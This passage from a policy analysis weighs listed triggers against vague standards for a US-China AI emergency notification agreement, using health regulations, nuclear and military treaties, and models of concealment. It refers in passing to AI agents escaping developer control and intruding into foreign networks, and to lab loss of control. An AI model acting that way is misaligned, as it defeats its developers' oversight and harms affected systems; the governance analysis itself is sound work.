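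Health officials also start with better facts. A laboratory can identify poliovirus, and a case definition specifies which symptoms and test results count as a case. Nothing comparable exists for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. The regulations give some idea of how much this matters, because they also cover events outside a health ministry's usual work. In Anema's survey, 88 per cent of focal points considered the annex fully relevant to smallpox, but only 45 per cent to chemical contamination and 27 per cent to infectious disease in animals. They also had less information about such events. Ninety-five per cent could get data on a new human influenza, compared with 29 per cent for a radiation leak. Interviewees said some hazards were hard to assess because there was no accepted ranking of pathogens and toxins.

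An AI duty desk would be more like a health ministry dealing with a radiation leak than one dealing with influenza, because private companies hold the logs and experts have not agreed on a scale of severity. The results for infectious disease are therefore probably close to the best an AI standard could achieve at first.

AI emergencies can also unfold faster than outbreaks. The health regulations allow governments up to 72 hours from the start of an assessment to a notification, which suits a disease that takes days to incubate. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a government that learned of it on the first day and used all the time allowed would have sent its warning about when the attack ended. OpenAI then took another week to recognise the agents as its own. Neither a rule nor a standard would have shortened that delay, but a simple test would have avoided adding to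 it.

The health system's permanent secretariat may be its most easily underestimated part. WHO trains focal points, publishes guidance, runs drills and commissions studies that reveal where officials disagree. The US-China channel has no such body. The two governments could still hold a yearly exercise on invented incidents, as countries in the Western Pacific do, and record what each side would have reported and why. This would give officials practice and a stock of agreed answers without waiting for emergencies. It would also identify the words the governments disagree on. Negotiators could then replace these with more definite ones and, judging by the health evidence, should begin with "serious".

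## Why do verification and distrust favour listed triggers?

A government that has to warn a rival about its own country's AI system has something at stake, unlike the health offices in Haustein's survey, and the rival usually cannot check what the government leaves out. Both facts favour a list of triggers, for reasons that Kaplow's formulas mostly omit. How strongly they favour it depends on how much of an AI emergency outsiders can see.

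### Who pays for a warning

A government that sends a warning admits that something went wrong at home, and may also reveal a security hole or a secret project. If it says nothing, much of the harm may fall on the other country. In Kaplow's terms, its private incentive to report can therefore be weaker than the social incentive. This gap matters more under a standard because advice about what a standard requires costs more than advice about a rule.

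Suppose an incident has a one in four chance of threatening the other country. If it does, a prompt warning prevents harm worth 40 staff-days, 32 abroad and 8 at home. Some of the harm falls at home because the other country may mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. Checking the incident is therefore worth an average of 10 staff-days to the two countries together, but only 2 to the government that has to do it. If a check takes one staff-day under the intrusion rule and three under the serious-threat standard, the government will check only under the rule. Under the standard, it will skip a check that would have left the two countries 7 staff-days better off on average.

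This result can fail when reporting is embarrassing. If each report also harms the government's reputation by the equivalent of 5 staff-days, checking is worth only 0.75 staff-days to it, and it will not check under either trigger. An easier test helps when a government is reluctant to spend the effort, but not when it would rather not know the answer.

### How a vague test excuses silence

Kaplow acknowledges that legislators may prefer a rule because it limits the discretion of officials they do not trust. The usual worry is that a police officer or judge will abuse a vague law against somebody else, but under a notification agreement, the government that applies the test must also obey it.

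*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) explains why treaties leave governments so much room for interpretation. Drafters cannot foresee every case, and they often cover a disagreement with words that each side can read its own way. This creates a "zone of ambiguity" in which nobody can say precisely what the treaty forbids, and more general language widens it. In domestic law, a court could settle the meaning, but governments generally cannot take each other to court unless both agree. A government accused of a violation can therefore defend its own reading, and a detached observer often cannot say that it is wrong.

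Suppose Beijing discovers in March that an American AI agent spent two days in a Chinese port's scheduling system in January. Under the serious-threat standard, Washington can reply that no ship was delayed and that its officials did not consider the threat serious. Beijing cannot show that they thought otherwise. Under the intrusion rule, Washington would have to claim that the agent never got in, that it had permission, or that nobody had told the government. Records could contradict each claim.

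Chayes and Chayes do accept that a general standard may work better than detailed regulations if the parties have some confidence in whoever will apply it. Their example is the North Atlantic Treaty, an agreement among allies. They also warn that detail creates loopholes, because naming some things implies that the others are allowed. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese imports, world trade rules prohibited the Nixon administration from imposing a quota, so its lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily". A government bound by the intrusion rule could try something similar by moving risky experiments to a company abroad, so that the AI system was no longer "under its jurisdiction".

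How much drafters should worry about bad faith depends partly on why governments break treaties. Chayes and Chayes think that governments seldom do so deliberately, and that unclear wording, limited capacity and slow social change explain most apparent violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They give the example of a school orchestra, which can rehearse less without making more mistakes if it switches to easier music.

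Their model of a tariff agreement illustrates the difficulty. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each would gain by cheating while the other keeps its promise. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

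A duty to report an intrusion that newspapers have already covered is like the 5 per cent cut. Reporting an escape that only one laboratory knows about is much harder, and a good record of reporting the first would not show that governments would report the second. In the model, the threat of retaliation deters the parties from cheating, so each has to be able to recognise when another has cheated.

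### What silence tells a rival

If Beijing learns of an incident that Washington did not report, it will want to know whether Washington hid it or made an honest mistake. In a hypothetical group of 100 governments in Washington's position, 20 act in bad faith and always stay silent. The other 80 act in good faith but fail to report 5 per cent of listed events through oversight. Under a vague test, they fail to report 60 per cent because they honestly consider many events too minor.

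| | Listed trigger | Vague test |
|---|---|---|
| Silent governments acting in bad faith | 20 | 20 |
| Silent governments acting in good faith | 4 | 48 |
| Probability that a silent government acted in bad faith | 20 ÷ 24 = 0.83 | 20 ÷ 68 = 0.29 |

Before the incident, Beijing would have put the probability of bad faith at 0.20. Silence about a listed event raises it to 0.83, while silence under the vague test raises it only to 0.29. The list also protects honest governments. If a rival retaliated against every silence it discovered under the vague test, 48 of the 68 governments it punished would have acted in good faith.

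The 60 per cent figure suits borderline events better than obvious emergencies. In Haustein's survey, up to 60 per cent of health offices would not have reported events that needed no report, but never more than 24 per cent would have failed to report events that did need one. If good-faith governments stay silent 24 per cent of the time, the probability that a silent government is acting in bad faith is 0.51 under the vague test. The gap between the triggers is therefore widest for borderline events, which governments are most likely to dispute.

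A rival's suspicion also affects the decision to report. Suppose reporting an incident does a government 10 units of harm through embarrassment, while losing the rival's trust completely would do 50. If the loss of trust is proportional to the probability of bad faith, a government that stays silent and is found out suffers about 42 units of harm under the list and 15 under the vague test. A government tempted to hide the incident will therefore report it under the list if the chance of exposure is above 24 per cent, but under the vague test only if the chance is above 68 per cent. This deterrent weakens somewhat as it succeeds, because when fewer governments conceal incidents, a larger share of the remaining silences are honest mistakes.

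### How early silence can shape a standard

Under a standard, a government can also influence what the test comes to mean. Kotowski and colleagues study this problem using the example of banks that should hold more capital. Their regulator can watch what firms do before deciding what to require. A single large bank can affect that decision by holding little capital and relying on the regulator's reluctance to make it change later, but one bank among hundreds cannot.

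Suppose, using the proportions from one of their illustrations, that taking care benefits everyone else by 75 and costs the bank either 10 or 100. Only the bank knows which. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the cost is 10, a rule that requires care produces an average net gain of 29, because it gains 65 when the cost is 10 and loses 25 when it is 100.

Under the standard, the result depends on the cost of changing course. If a change costs 70, the bank does nothing. Forcing even a low-cost bank to change would cost 80 for a benefit of 75, so the regulator leaves it alone and the gain is zero. If a change costs 20, the bank expects the regulator to insist and takes care from the start. The regulator then sets a lenient requirement, and only a high-cost bank finds it worth scaling back. The average gain is 31, slightly more than under the rule.

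Emergency warnings resemble cases where it is hard to change course, since nobody can send a timely warning after the attack is over. The United States and China are also more like a single large bank than one bank among hundreds. If the United States does not report its first three moderately serious incidents and China chooses not to object, "serious" comes to mean something worse than those three.

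Chayes and Chayes describe a possible precedent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required certain Soviet and American radars to be built on the edge of each country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this contributed to the Soviet decision to put the next one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

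In the banking model, the regulator can see exactly what each bank has done and force it to comply. Neither government has these powers. The comparison therefore supports the narrower point that two governments applying a standard to themselves have an incentive to set low expectations early.

### Adding missed warnings to Kaplow's comparison

Kaplow's formulas contain no term for an emergency that nobody reports. The following extension, which is not in his article, adds one. It needs three quantities:

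- u is the list's omission rate.
- w is the withholding rate under the list, the share of listed emergencies that the government nevertheless does not report.
- v is the withholding rate under the standard, which is assumed to cover every emergency.

Both withholding rates include honest mistakes as well as concealment.

The list loses a share u of the warnings because it does not name the event. Of the remaining 1 − u, the government withholds a share w. The total share of missed warnings is therefore u + (1 − u)w under the list and v under the standard. If n screened events produce np emergencies and each missed warning does harm H, the list costs more overall when

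k + npH[u + (1 − u)w] > nc + npe + npHv.

When a missed warning costs far more than drafting and checking, the other terms hardly matter, and the standard wins if

v < u + (1 − u)w.

The table applies this test when governments withhold 10 per cent of listed emergencies and 30 per cent of emergencies under the standard.

| Omission rate (u) | Warnings missed under the list | Warnings missed under the standard | Better trigger |
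|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.30 | List |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.30 | List |
| 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Neither |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 | Standard |
| 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.30 | Standard |

The omission rates of 0.08 and 0.45 come from the earlier example with 28 types of event, where the higher rate applied if the rare types were more dangerous.

The short version of the formula works even if the harm is not enormous. With the earlier figures, 200 screened events include two emergencies, and the list saves a net 80 staff-days of drafting, checking and review. At an omission rate of 0.4, the list also misses an average of 0.32 more warnings than the standard. The standard is better if each missed warning does harm worth more than 250 staff-days, and the closure of a hospital could easily exceed that.

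Under the formula, governments that never report anything do not affect the choice of trigger, because they give no warning under either one. Distrust of these governments is therefore not a reason to prefer a list. If the rates of silence among the 100 governments in the silence example apply to genuine emergencies, the list is better as long as it omits less than 58 per cent of emergencies, whether none, 20 or 50 of the governments act in bad faith.

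Distrust favours a list only if some governments would report a listed event but use a vague test as an excuse to stay silent. Suppose the risk of exposure makes all 20 bad-faith governments behave like the others under the list, but not under the vague test. The break-even omission rate then rises from 58 to 66 per cent.

These high figures assume that good-faith governments miss 60 per cent of emergencies under the standard. If they miss 24 per cent, the list is better only if it omits less than 20 per cent of emergencies, or less than 36 per cent if it also deters concealment. A list of named diseases would have missed at least 41 per cent of the serious outbreaks in Edelstein's study. If AI emergencies are as hard to foresee as new diseases, a standard could still be better than a list even when there is considerable distrust.

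All these results treat every missed warning as equally harmful and ignore false alarms. A list does worse than the formula suggests if the events it omits are the worst ones, and a standard may do worse if needless warnings frighten a rival.

### What outsiders can see of an AI emergency

The main objection to the argument for lists is that a list helps a rival judge a government's honesty only if the rival can find out that a listed event happened. For many AI events, the only evidence is inside the company that developed the system.

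| Listed event | What the other government could observe | What it probably could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent enters a computer in its territory | Records on that computer, if somebody looks | Whose agent it was and whether anyone sent it deliberately |
| An AI system shuts down a hospital in its territory | The closure | Whether AI caused it |
| Thieves copy a model's weights abroad | Usually nothing, unless the copy turns up | The theft itself |
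| A developer abroad loses control of a model inside its laboratory | Nothing | Almost everything |

The intrusion rule is easier to verify than most other possible triggers because some of the evidence is in the country that should receive the warning. But victims can miss that evidence, as the Indian organisations in CERT-In's advisory did.

Outsiders revealed two of the five main 2026 cases listed earlier, or 40 per cent. If that were the chance of exposure, a government in the example above would report an incident under the list but not under the vague test. The true chance is probably lower, because the five cases include only incidents that became public.

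Checking the AI products that companies sell would not help much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that these checks would miss large systems kept from the public, including those used for cyberattacks or unsafe research. Several of the 2026 intrusions happened during training or testing, before there was a product to check.

Gomez and colleagues point out that a trigger depends on definitions, which are useful only if somebody holds the data needed to apply them. A listed trigger that applies only after harm occurs, like California's item on stolen weights, can be as hard to verify as a vague one because the developer may never learn of the harm. Drafters would do better to list the earliest fact that one identifiable company can observe, such as unauthorised copying of the weights.

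A government may also stay silent because its companies have told it nothing. Suppose good-faith governments never hear about 40 per cent of events, and the earlier rates of silence apply only to the rest. The probability that a silent government is acting in bad faith then falls from 0.83 to 0.37 under the list, and from 0.29 to 0.25 under the vague test. The list loses most of its advantage because "we did not know" is a believable excuse under either trigger.

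### Audits, domestic duties and discovery

Audits would make concealment riskier. In the deterrence example, an auditor who read a random quarter of a developer's incident files would have a 25 per cent chance of finding a given hidden event, which is just enough to make the government report under the list. To have the same effect under the vague test, the auditor would have to read more than two-thirds of the files and argue about which incidents were serious.

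Scher and Thiergart (2024) find in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the best technical verification methods do not exist yet, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. They acknowledge that this would take considerable political will. There is little sign of such will between Washington and Beijing. In The Straits Times, Kyle Chan calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

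Domestic reporting duties require less trust, since each government inspects only its own companies. They would also make ignorance a weaker excuse, because a rival could read the law and see what the government should have known. California's SB 53 already imposes some duties of this kind. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that large developers must send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must also set up channels for employees to report safety concerns.

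The penalty for failing to report an incident is at most $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. A company might well prefer to risk the fine if a report would drive customers away.

A domestic reporting duty also has to cover at least the events on the international list. SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, as Pho reported, so Washington could not have relied on it to learn of the attack. The domestic deadline would need attention too, because under either illustrative clause the 24 hours for warning Beijing would start only when Washington learned of the event. SB 53 usually gives developers 15 days to report to the state, so Washington could learn of an event more than two weeks after the developer did.

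Employees may be the best source for events that leave no trace outside the company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concludes that satellites and other national intelligence methods would not detect every dangerous violation. It therefore includes channels for people inside an organisation to report what they know, modelled on International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. The commentary notes that the IAEA has benefited from intelligence shared by governments, as with Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. It adds that the EU's AI Act protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act.

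An employee or outside researcher can more easily show that a listed event occurred than that an incident was "serious", because one access record may be enough to prove the event. But discovery often comes too late to replace a warning, as it did in the four-month delay over the German wiki.

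## What did nuclear and military agreements choose?

Rival governments have already had to choose between lists and general standards for reporting nuclear accidents, missile launches and troop movements. Their agreements mostly fit the prediction from Kaplow's cost analysis that they would list frequent, uniform events and use a standard for the rest. If distrust had determined the choice, the agreements would have listed rare events too. However, the listed events also had other features in common.

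### Washington and Moscow in 1971 and 1988

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents. Two working groups negotiated this agreement and another to improve the two countries' hotline alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and the governments signed both on 30 September, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

Article 2 requires immediate notice of an accidental or unauthorised incident, or "any other unexplained incident involving a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon", if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. This is a standard, because if a bomber crashes with a bomb on board, an officer has to judge whether the bomb might explode and whether the other side might mistake the explosion for an attack. Article 3 applies a similar test to unidentified objects on missile-warning systems and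 to signs of interference with those systems.

Article 4 is a rule requiring each government to announce in advance any planned missile launch that will go beyond its territory in the direction of the other country. The two rivals accepted all three articles on the same day, so their level of distrust cannot explain why they wrote a rule for launches and a standard for accidents.

The rule for launches left large gaps, which later agreements closed slowly. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* prints the 1988 text with a short history and describes what each agreement covered. An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile.

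| Agreement | Launches that required notice | Launches that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Planned launches leaving national territory towards the other country | All others |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Launches that endangered ships or aircraft on the high seas | Launches over land (and the notice did not have to mention a missile) |
| SALT II, 1979, never ratified | Several ICBMs at once, or one ICBM leaving national territory | A single ICBM landing at home, and every launch from a submarine |
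| Launch agreement, 1988 | Any ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile | Shorter-range missiles |

The 1988 agreement covers "any launch of a strategic ballistic missile". The government must give the planned date, the launch area and the landing area at least 24 hours beforehand. The drafters dropped the conditions about direction and number, which closed most of the gaps and spared officials from having to work out whether a flight path points towards the other country.

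This rule took very little extra work to write. Ronald Reagan had proposed notice of all such launches in 1982, and negotiators had since put similar wording into the draft of a larger arms treaty, START. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the United States suggested in mid-May 1988 taking the provision out and signing it separately. The two sides did so on 31 May.

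The statement adds that both countries launched these missiles "from time to time" for testing and training. That is vague, but because the treaty has unlimited duration, launches need not be frequent to justify the drafting. In the earlier invented figures, two delegations spent 80 staff-days on an item, and the rule saved 2 staff-days per check. The item would then save as much staff time as it took after 40 launches, or just over one a year between 1988 and 2026. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia still use the launch agreement. India and Pakistan have a similar one, and so do Russia and China, so China has already accepted launches as a listed trigger in an agreement with another nuclear power.

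The rules defined precisely when a notice was due, but they did not require either side to reveal much. For a launch from a submarine, the notifying government can give the location as a quarter of an ocean, and it decides how large to draw the impact area. An AI notice could likewise state that an agent had entered a foreign network without explaining the weakness the agent used.

Regular notices also keep the channel working. They travel through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that staff test the line with human contact every two hours and sometimes send messages that no treaty requires. If governments used the channel only for rare emergencies, they would need drills to get this much practice.

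### Frequency or observability?

Launches were more frequent than nuclear accidents and easier for the other side to see. By 1988 both countries had satellites that could detect the heat of a rising missile, so a government that skipped a notice could expect its rival to find out. That risk of detection makes a listed trigger more useful between parties that distrust each other. Notices were also needed because the other side could see a launch and mistake it for an attack.

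So the contrast between Article 2 and the 1988 agreement cannot show whether frequency or observability mattered more. Article 3 helps a little, because its drafters chose a standard for an event that was probably frequent but hidden. A radar that runs all day probably detects unidentified objects more often than a government tests a missile, but the other government cannot see its screen.

Observability may be the reason, but there are other possible reasons. A falling satellite and a faulty computer chip can both produce an alarming signal, and one numerical threshold would not suit both. The rival would also have learned from a threshold how sensitive the radar was. Properly separating frequency from observability requires an event that is rare but visible.

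### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

A large radiation leak is such an event. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. Governments then wrote the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), published in the United Nations Treaty Series. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

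The convention lists places and activities: nuclear reactors, fuel-cycle plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and the use of radioisotopes in fields such as medicine and to power spacecraft. An accident involving one of these requires notice only if radioactive material escapes or is likely to, and if the material crosses or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

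Under the nuclear convention, governments must report an accident only if it involves something on the list and also meets the standard, so the list can only reduce the number of reports. Under the health regulations, by contrast, a case of smallpox is reportable without any further judgement. Nuclear weapons are missing from the convention's list because the states that owned them did not want international rules for their armed forces. A leak from a submarine's reactor can therefore require notice even though a leak from a warhead on the same submarine does not. Under Article 3, governments "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, but they are not required to.

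The convention gives no dose or quantity at which a release becomes significant, and its drafters had little time to agree on one. The IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986) dates the decision to convene government experts to 21 May. The agency later told the United Nations that the experts, who met in July and August, produced two conventions by consensus in four weeks. Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the accident.

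The negotiators also had no accepted numerical threshold to copy. At the September session, one delegate asked the IAEA to work towards an international understanding on threshold values for radiation doses and concentrations. The convention's scope was contentious enough that the IAEA's published negotiating record includes a separate set of proposals on it. Time pressure and the lack of an agreed threshold are therefore the most likely explanations for why the convention sets no number, though neither proves what the negotiators were thinking.

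Even a simple threshold would have needed detailed drafting. IRSN (2023), the French radiation protection institute, warns that air readings from different countries are comparable only after accounting for how long each station collected its sample. If a cloud passes in one day at a concentration of 70 units, a one-day sample reads 70 and a seven-day sample averages 10. A treaty with a limit of 50 would also have to specify the sampling time.

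Adding a number now would be hard. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all the states in the convention, which is nearly 90 governments, and then binds only those that accept it. Courts have not set a number either. The convention allows governments to take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if talks don't settle it within a year, but each government can opt out when it joins. China and Bahrain both did, according to the IAEA's list of reservations. China can therefore decide that a leak was insignificant without a court or arbitrator reviewing the decision, which leaves no precedent for later cases.

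Nobody seems to have published a count of how often governments have invoked the convention. Without that count and a list of the accidents that should have led to a notice, it is impossible to estimate how often governments withhold notices. The best evidence about withholding comes from a single episode.

### Ruthenium over Europe in 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced in nuclear reactors. The IAEA asked its members for measurements in early October. They sent their data, but none reported an accident or said it knew of a source.

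The suspected source was Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that Russia's weather service had found "extremely high pollution" at two stations in the region. One reading was 986 times the previous month's level and the other 440 times. The service still said the release posed no threat to health and stayed within legal limits. Mayak denied being the source, and Russian officials suggested that a satellite's power unit had burned up on re-entry.

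An international commission met in Moscow on 31 January 2018. According to BGE, Germany's radioactive waste company, the commission estimated that the air had contained about 100 terabecquerels of ruthenium-106, enough for 100 trillion radioactive decays per second, but found no health hazard anywhere that stations had detected it. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that the commission never agreed on where the material came from. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) describes a 2019 study that again pointed to a release from Mayak, possibly during an attempt to make a radioactive source for a physics experiment. Russian officials continued to deny that the material came from Mayak.

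Even if Mayak was responsible, Russia may not have broken the convention. It could argue that a release too weak to endanger anyone abroad had no "radiological safety significance". The best reply is that the convention covers releases that *could* have such significance. Officials at the site of a large leak might not have known that it would be harmless by the time it reached Romania. But to judge this, outsiders would need to know what those officials had measured, and when.

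A numerical threshold would have removed this argument. If the convention had required notice of any release above one terabecquerel, a release of 100 would have qualified. But a threshold would not have settled the main dispute, because Russia denied that the release came from its plant and could have made the same denial under a numerical rule. Dozens of stations detected the plume, but their measurements could not prove who had released it. Victims of AI intrusions can often detect the intrusion but not prove who was responsible.

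The case is therefore weaker evidence against standards than it first appears. It does show that the source of an event visible across a continent can still be denied for years.

### Exercises and unusual troop movements

Large troop movements are visible too, and the Vienna Document covers them with both a rule and a standard. It is a politically binding agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, the United States and nearly all of Europe. Governments must notify one another before any military activity involving at least 9,000 troops and allow observers at any involving at least 13,000, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012).

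Exercises suit a rule because armies hold them regularly and can count the soldiers in advance. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 required notice only above 25,000 troops. Drafters later lowered that threshold and added others. The 1992 Vienna Document, which FAS reproduces, also covers temporary increases in personnel lasting more than 21 days, with thresholds of 1,500 extra troops in an active combat unit or 5,000 in an active formation. This is a complex rule of the kind Diver described for pilots.

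When a rule depends on troop numbers, a state can declare a figure just below the threshold, and others may be unable to check it. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, 300 below the number that would have required them to invite observers. Several Western governments believed that the true figure was much higher. Satellites can show that an exercise is taking place, but they cannot count soldiers precisely enough to detect a difference of 300.

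The document also waives the usual 42 days' notice for exercises that begin without advance warning to the troops, so that armies can test their readiness. By late 2020, Russian and Western forces were holding more of these snap exercises near borders, according to the *Vienna Document* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Proposals to lower the thresholds had made no progress, and Russia objected to updating the document without a broader arms control agreement.

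The OSCE text covers everything else with a mechanism for consultation and cooperation. It applies to "unusual and unscheduled activities of their military forces outside their normal peacetime locations" that are militarily significant and worry another government. The worried government may ask for an explanation, and the other has 48 hours to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the worried government can call a meeting.

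This standard sets no numerical threshold, and the government that feels threatened applies it first. Bessent's "serious incident" instead leaves the first judgement to the government that has a reason to hide the incident. But a government can ask only about what it has noticed, so Beijing could not use such a procedure to learn of an escape inside an American laboratory.

Governments used the procedure in several crises before 2022. Austria invoked it over the Yugoslav army's operations in 1991. Ukraine and other countries invoked it over Russian forces in 2014, and Ukraine did so again in April 2021, when Russia massed troops near its border. Russia did not attend the meeting that Ukraine then requested, and invaded ten months later. The standard gave Ukraine a formal way to ask about the troops, but neither it nor a lower numerical threshold could have made Russia answer.

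### Comparing the triggers

The ratings below are rough judgements about how each event looked to the governments concerned.

| Trigger | Frequency | Uniformity | Visible to the other side? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon incident (1971) | Rare | Low | An explosion is; a near miss usually is not | Standard |
| Strange signal on a warning system (1971) | Probably frequent | Low | No | Standard |
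| Missile launch towards the other country (1971) | Recurrent | High | Yes | Rule |
| Any strategic missile launch (1988) | Recurrent | High | Yes | Rule |
| Nuclear accident affecting another country (1986) | Rare | Low | The plume is; its source may not be | Standard, limited to listed facilities and activities |
| Exercise with at least 9,000 troops (Vienna Document) | Frequent | High | Yes, but not the exact number | Rule |
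| Unusual military activity (Vienna Document) | Rare | Low | Usually | Standard |

Observability alone does not explain the pattern. Unusual troop movements are about as visible as exercises, yet governments wrote a standard for these movements rather than a rule. Rivals may still need to be able to observe an event to agree on a rule for it, since the other side can see every event in the table that has a listed trigger. The health regulations list diseases that a government could hide, but they operate through WHO and mostly among countries that are not rivals.

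Frequency fits better, though the strange radar signals are probably the exception. Uniformity fits every row, but this is partly circular. A missile launched from a silo in Kazakhstan and one launched from a submarine in the Barents Sea look like the same type of event because the 1988 agreement requires the same information about both. If the drafters had not found a common description, the launches might now seem dissimilar.

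The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a standard in 1971, which shows that rivals can do so. But the table's seven triggers, drawn from four agreements, are too few to measure how much frequency, uniformity or observability matters. The triggers are also not independent, because the 1988 agreement refers to the 1971 one and several triggers come from the same document. The table also leaves out failed negotiations, which might include attempts to list rare events.

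A trigger's form also doesn't show whether the trigger worked. The United States and the Soviet Union may have exchanged warnings about nuclear accidents in secret, or kept quiet about accidents that nobody else discovered.

Advance planning could explain the pattern in the table as well as uniformity does. All three rules cover events that a government plans and announces beforehand, while the standards cover accidents, unexplained signals and movements outside the normal schedule. A government can announce a missile test without embarrassment, and the official who reports it knows the date in advance. An AI emergency offers neither advantage, so the success of launch notices is weak evidence that governments would report an escaped agent under an equally clear rule.

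The closest AI equivalent of a missile test is a planned experiment, such as the tests in which several of the 2026 intrusions began. Governments could require a day's notice before a developer runs a large test of agents that can attack computer networks. The notice would help only if the other government could connect a later intrusion to that test.

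## Can one agreement use both a list and a standard?

An agreement can combine a list and a standard, as the health regulations already do. This is possible because, as Kaplow points out, the choice between them is a matter of degree. Negotiators can name some events in advance and leave officials to judge the rest, or they can fix the questions that officials must answer about every event.

### Four ways to combine them

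The most familiar design is a list with a catch-all clause. Parchomovsky and Stein (2016) call this a catalog: a law that names specific items sharing an obvious feature, then lets courts add others through words such as "and the like". They argue that a catalog can give people certainty at a lower cost than a rule. Under a notification trigger, the duty official, instead of a court, would have to decide what else belongs. The shared feature limits what the official can add. If every listed item is a kind of unauthorised access, "and the like" probably does not cover a market crash. Drafters who want to cover emergencies unlike those listed have to write a separate general test.

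Drafters could instead presume that a listed event is reportable unless the government shows that it was harmless. This could spare the other government many trivial notices if few listed events prove to be emergencies. But officials who argue that an intrusion was harmless must investigate it much as they would under a standard, so the list saves little work on that event. A government also cannot show a rival that an event was harmless without revealing it, so it would have to record its reasons at the time and produce the record if the rival found out later. The 1986 nuclear convention also lets officials decide that an accident at a listed facility needs no notice, but it does not presume that the accident is reportable.

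A third kind of trigger is a fixed set of questions with a fixed rule for combining the answers, as in the health regulations. It can cover events that nobody foresaw, but an official who wants to stay silent may need to change only one answer.

Finally, governments could agree that they must report listed events and may consult about anything else. They would only have to agree on the list, and an official could raise an unlisted event without conceding that the treaty required it. But a government that kept quiet about an unlisted emergency would break no promise, so a rival could infer little about its honesty from its silence.

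The table uses the same invented rates as earlier. The list omits 40 per cent of emergencies (u). Governments withhold 10 per cent of listed emergencies (w) and 30 per cent of emergencies under a standard (v).

| Design | What drafters settle | What officials judge later | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with a catch-all clause | The listed events | Every other event | 18 per cent |
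| Presumption, with no catch-all clause | The usual answer for listed events | Whether a listed event was harmless | At least 46 per cent |
| Fixed questions | The questions and how to combine the answers | The answers | 10 to 30 per cent, if withholding falls between the two rates |
| Strict duty with optional consultation | The listed events | Whether to mention anything else | 26 per cent if governments volunteer half of the unlisted emergencies, 46 per cent if they volunteer none |

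### What a catch-all clause adds, and how it can fail

At these rates, a list alone misses 46 of every 100 emergencies and a standard alone misses 30, as before. If the list has a catch-all clause, governments withhold six of the 60 listed emergencies and 12 of the other 40, for a total of 18.

This calculation assumes that officials apply the clause as conscientiously as they would a standard on its own, but they may not. A list gives a reluctant government the extra excuse that the drafters would have named the event if they had wanted it reported. Chayes and Chayes gave the same warning about detailed treaties.

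If x is the share of unlisted emergencies that governments withhold, the combination misses

(1 − u)w + ux.

With the same figures, that is 6 per cent plus 40 per cent of x. It exceeds the 30 per cent missed under a standard alone once x is above 60 per cent. The break-even point depends on how much the list leaves out:

| Omission rate of the list (u) | Missed by the combination if x is 30 per cent | Value of x above which a standard alone is better |
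|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 12 per cent | None |
| 0.25 | 15 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 0.40 | 18 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 0.60 | 22 per cent | 43 per cent |

A short list is therefore the riskiest kind to combine with a general clause. It settles few cases, yet it still provides the excuse.

The health evidence suggests that a list need not often become an excuse for leaving unlisted events unreported. The offices in Haustein's survey also had a list of diseases, and most still chose to report each unlisted event that the experts wanted reported. But they had nothing to lose by reporting, unlike a government hiding a laboratory accident.

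Adding the clause to a list cannot cause more emergencies to be missed, as long as governments keep reporting listed events as before. If they ignored the clause completely, the total missed would return to 46 per cent. The clause does create extra work, because unlisted events have to be checked.

### Europe's rules for computer failures at banks

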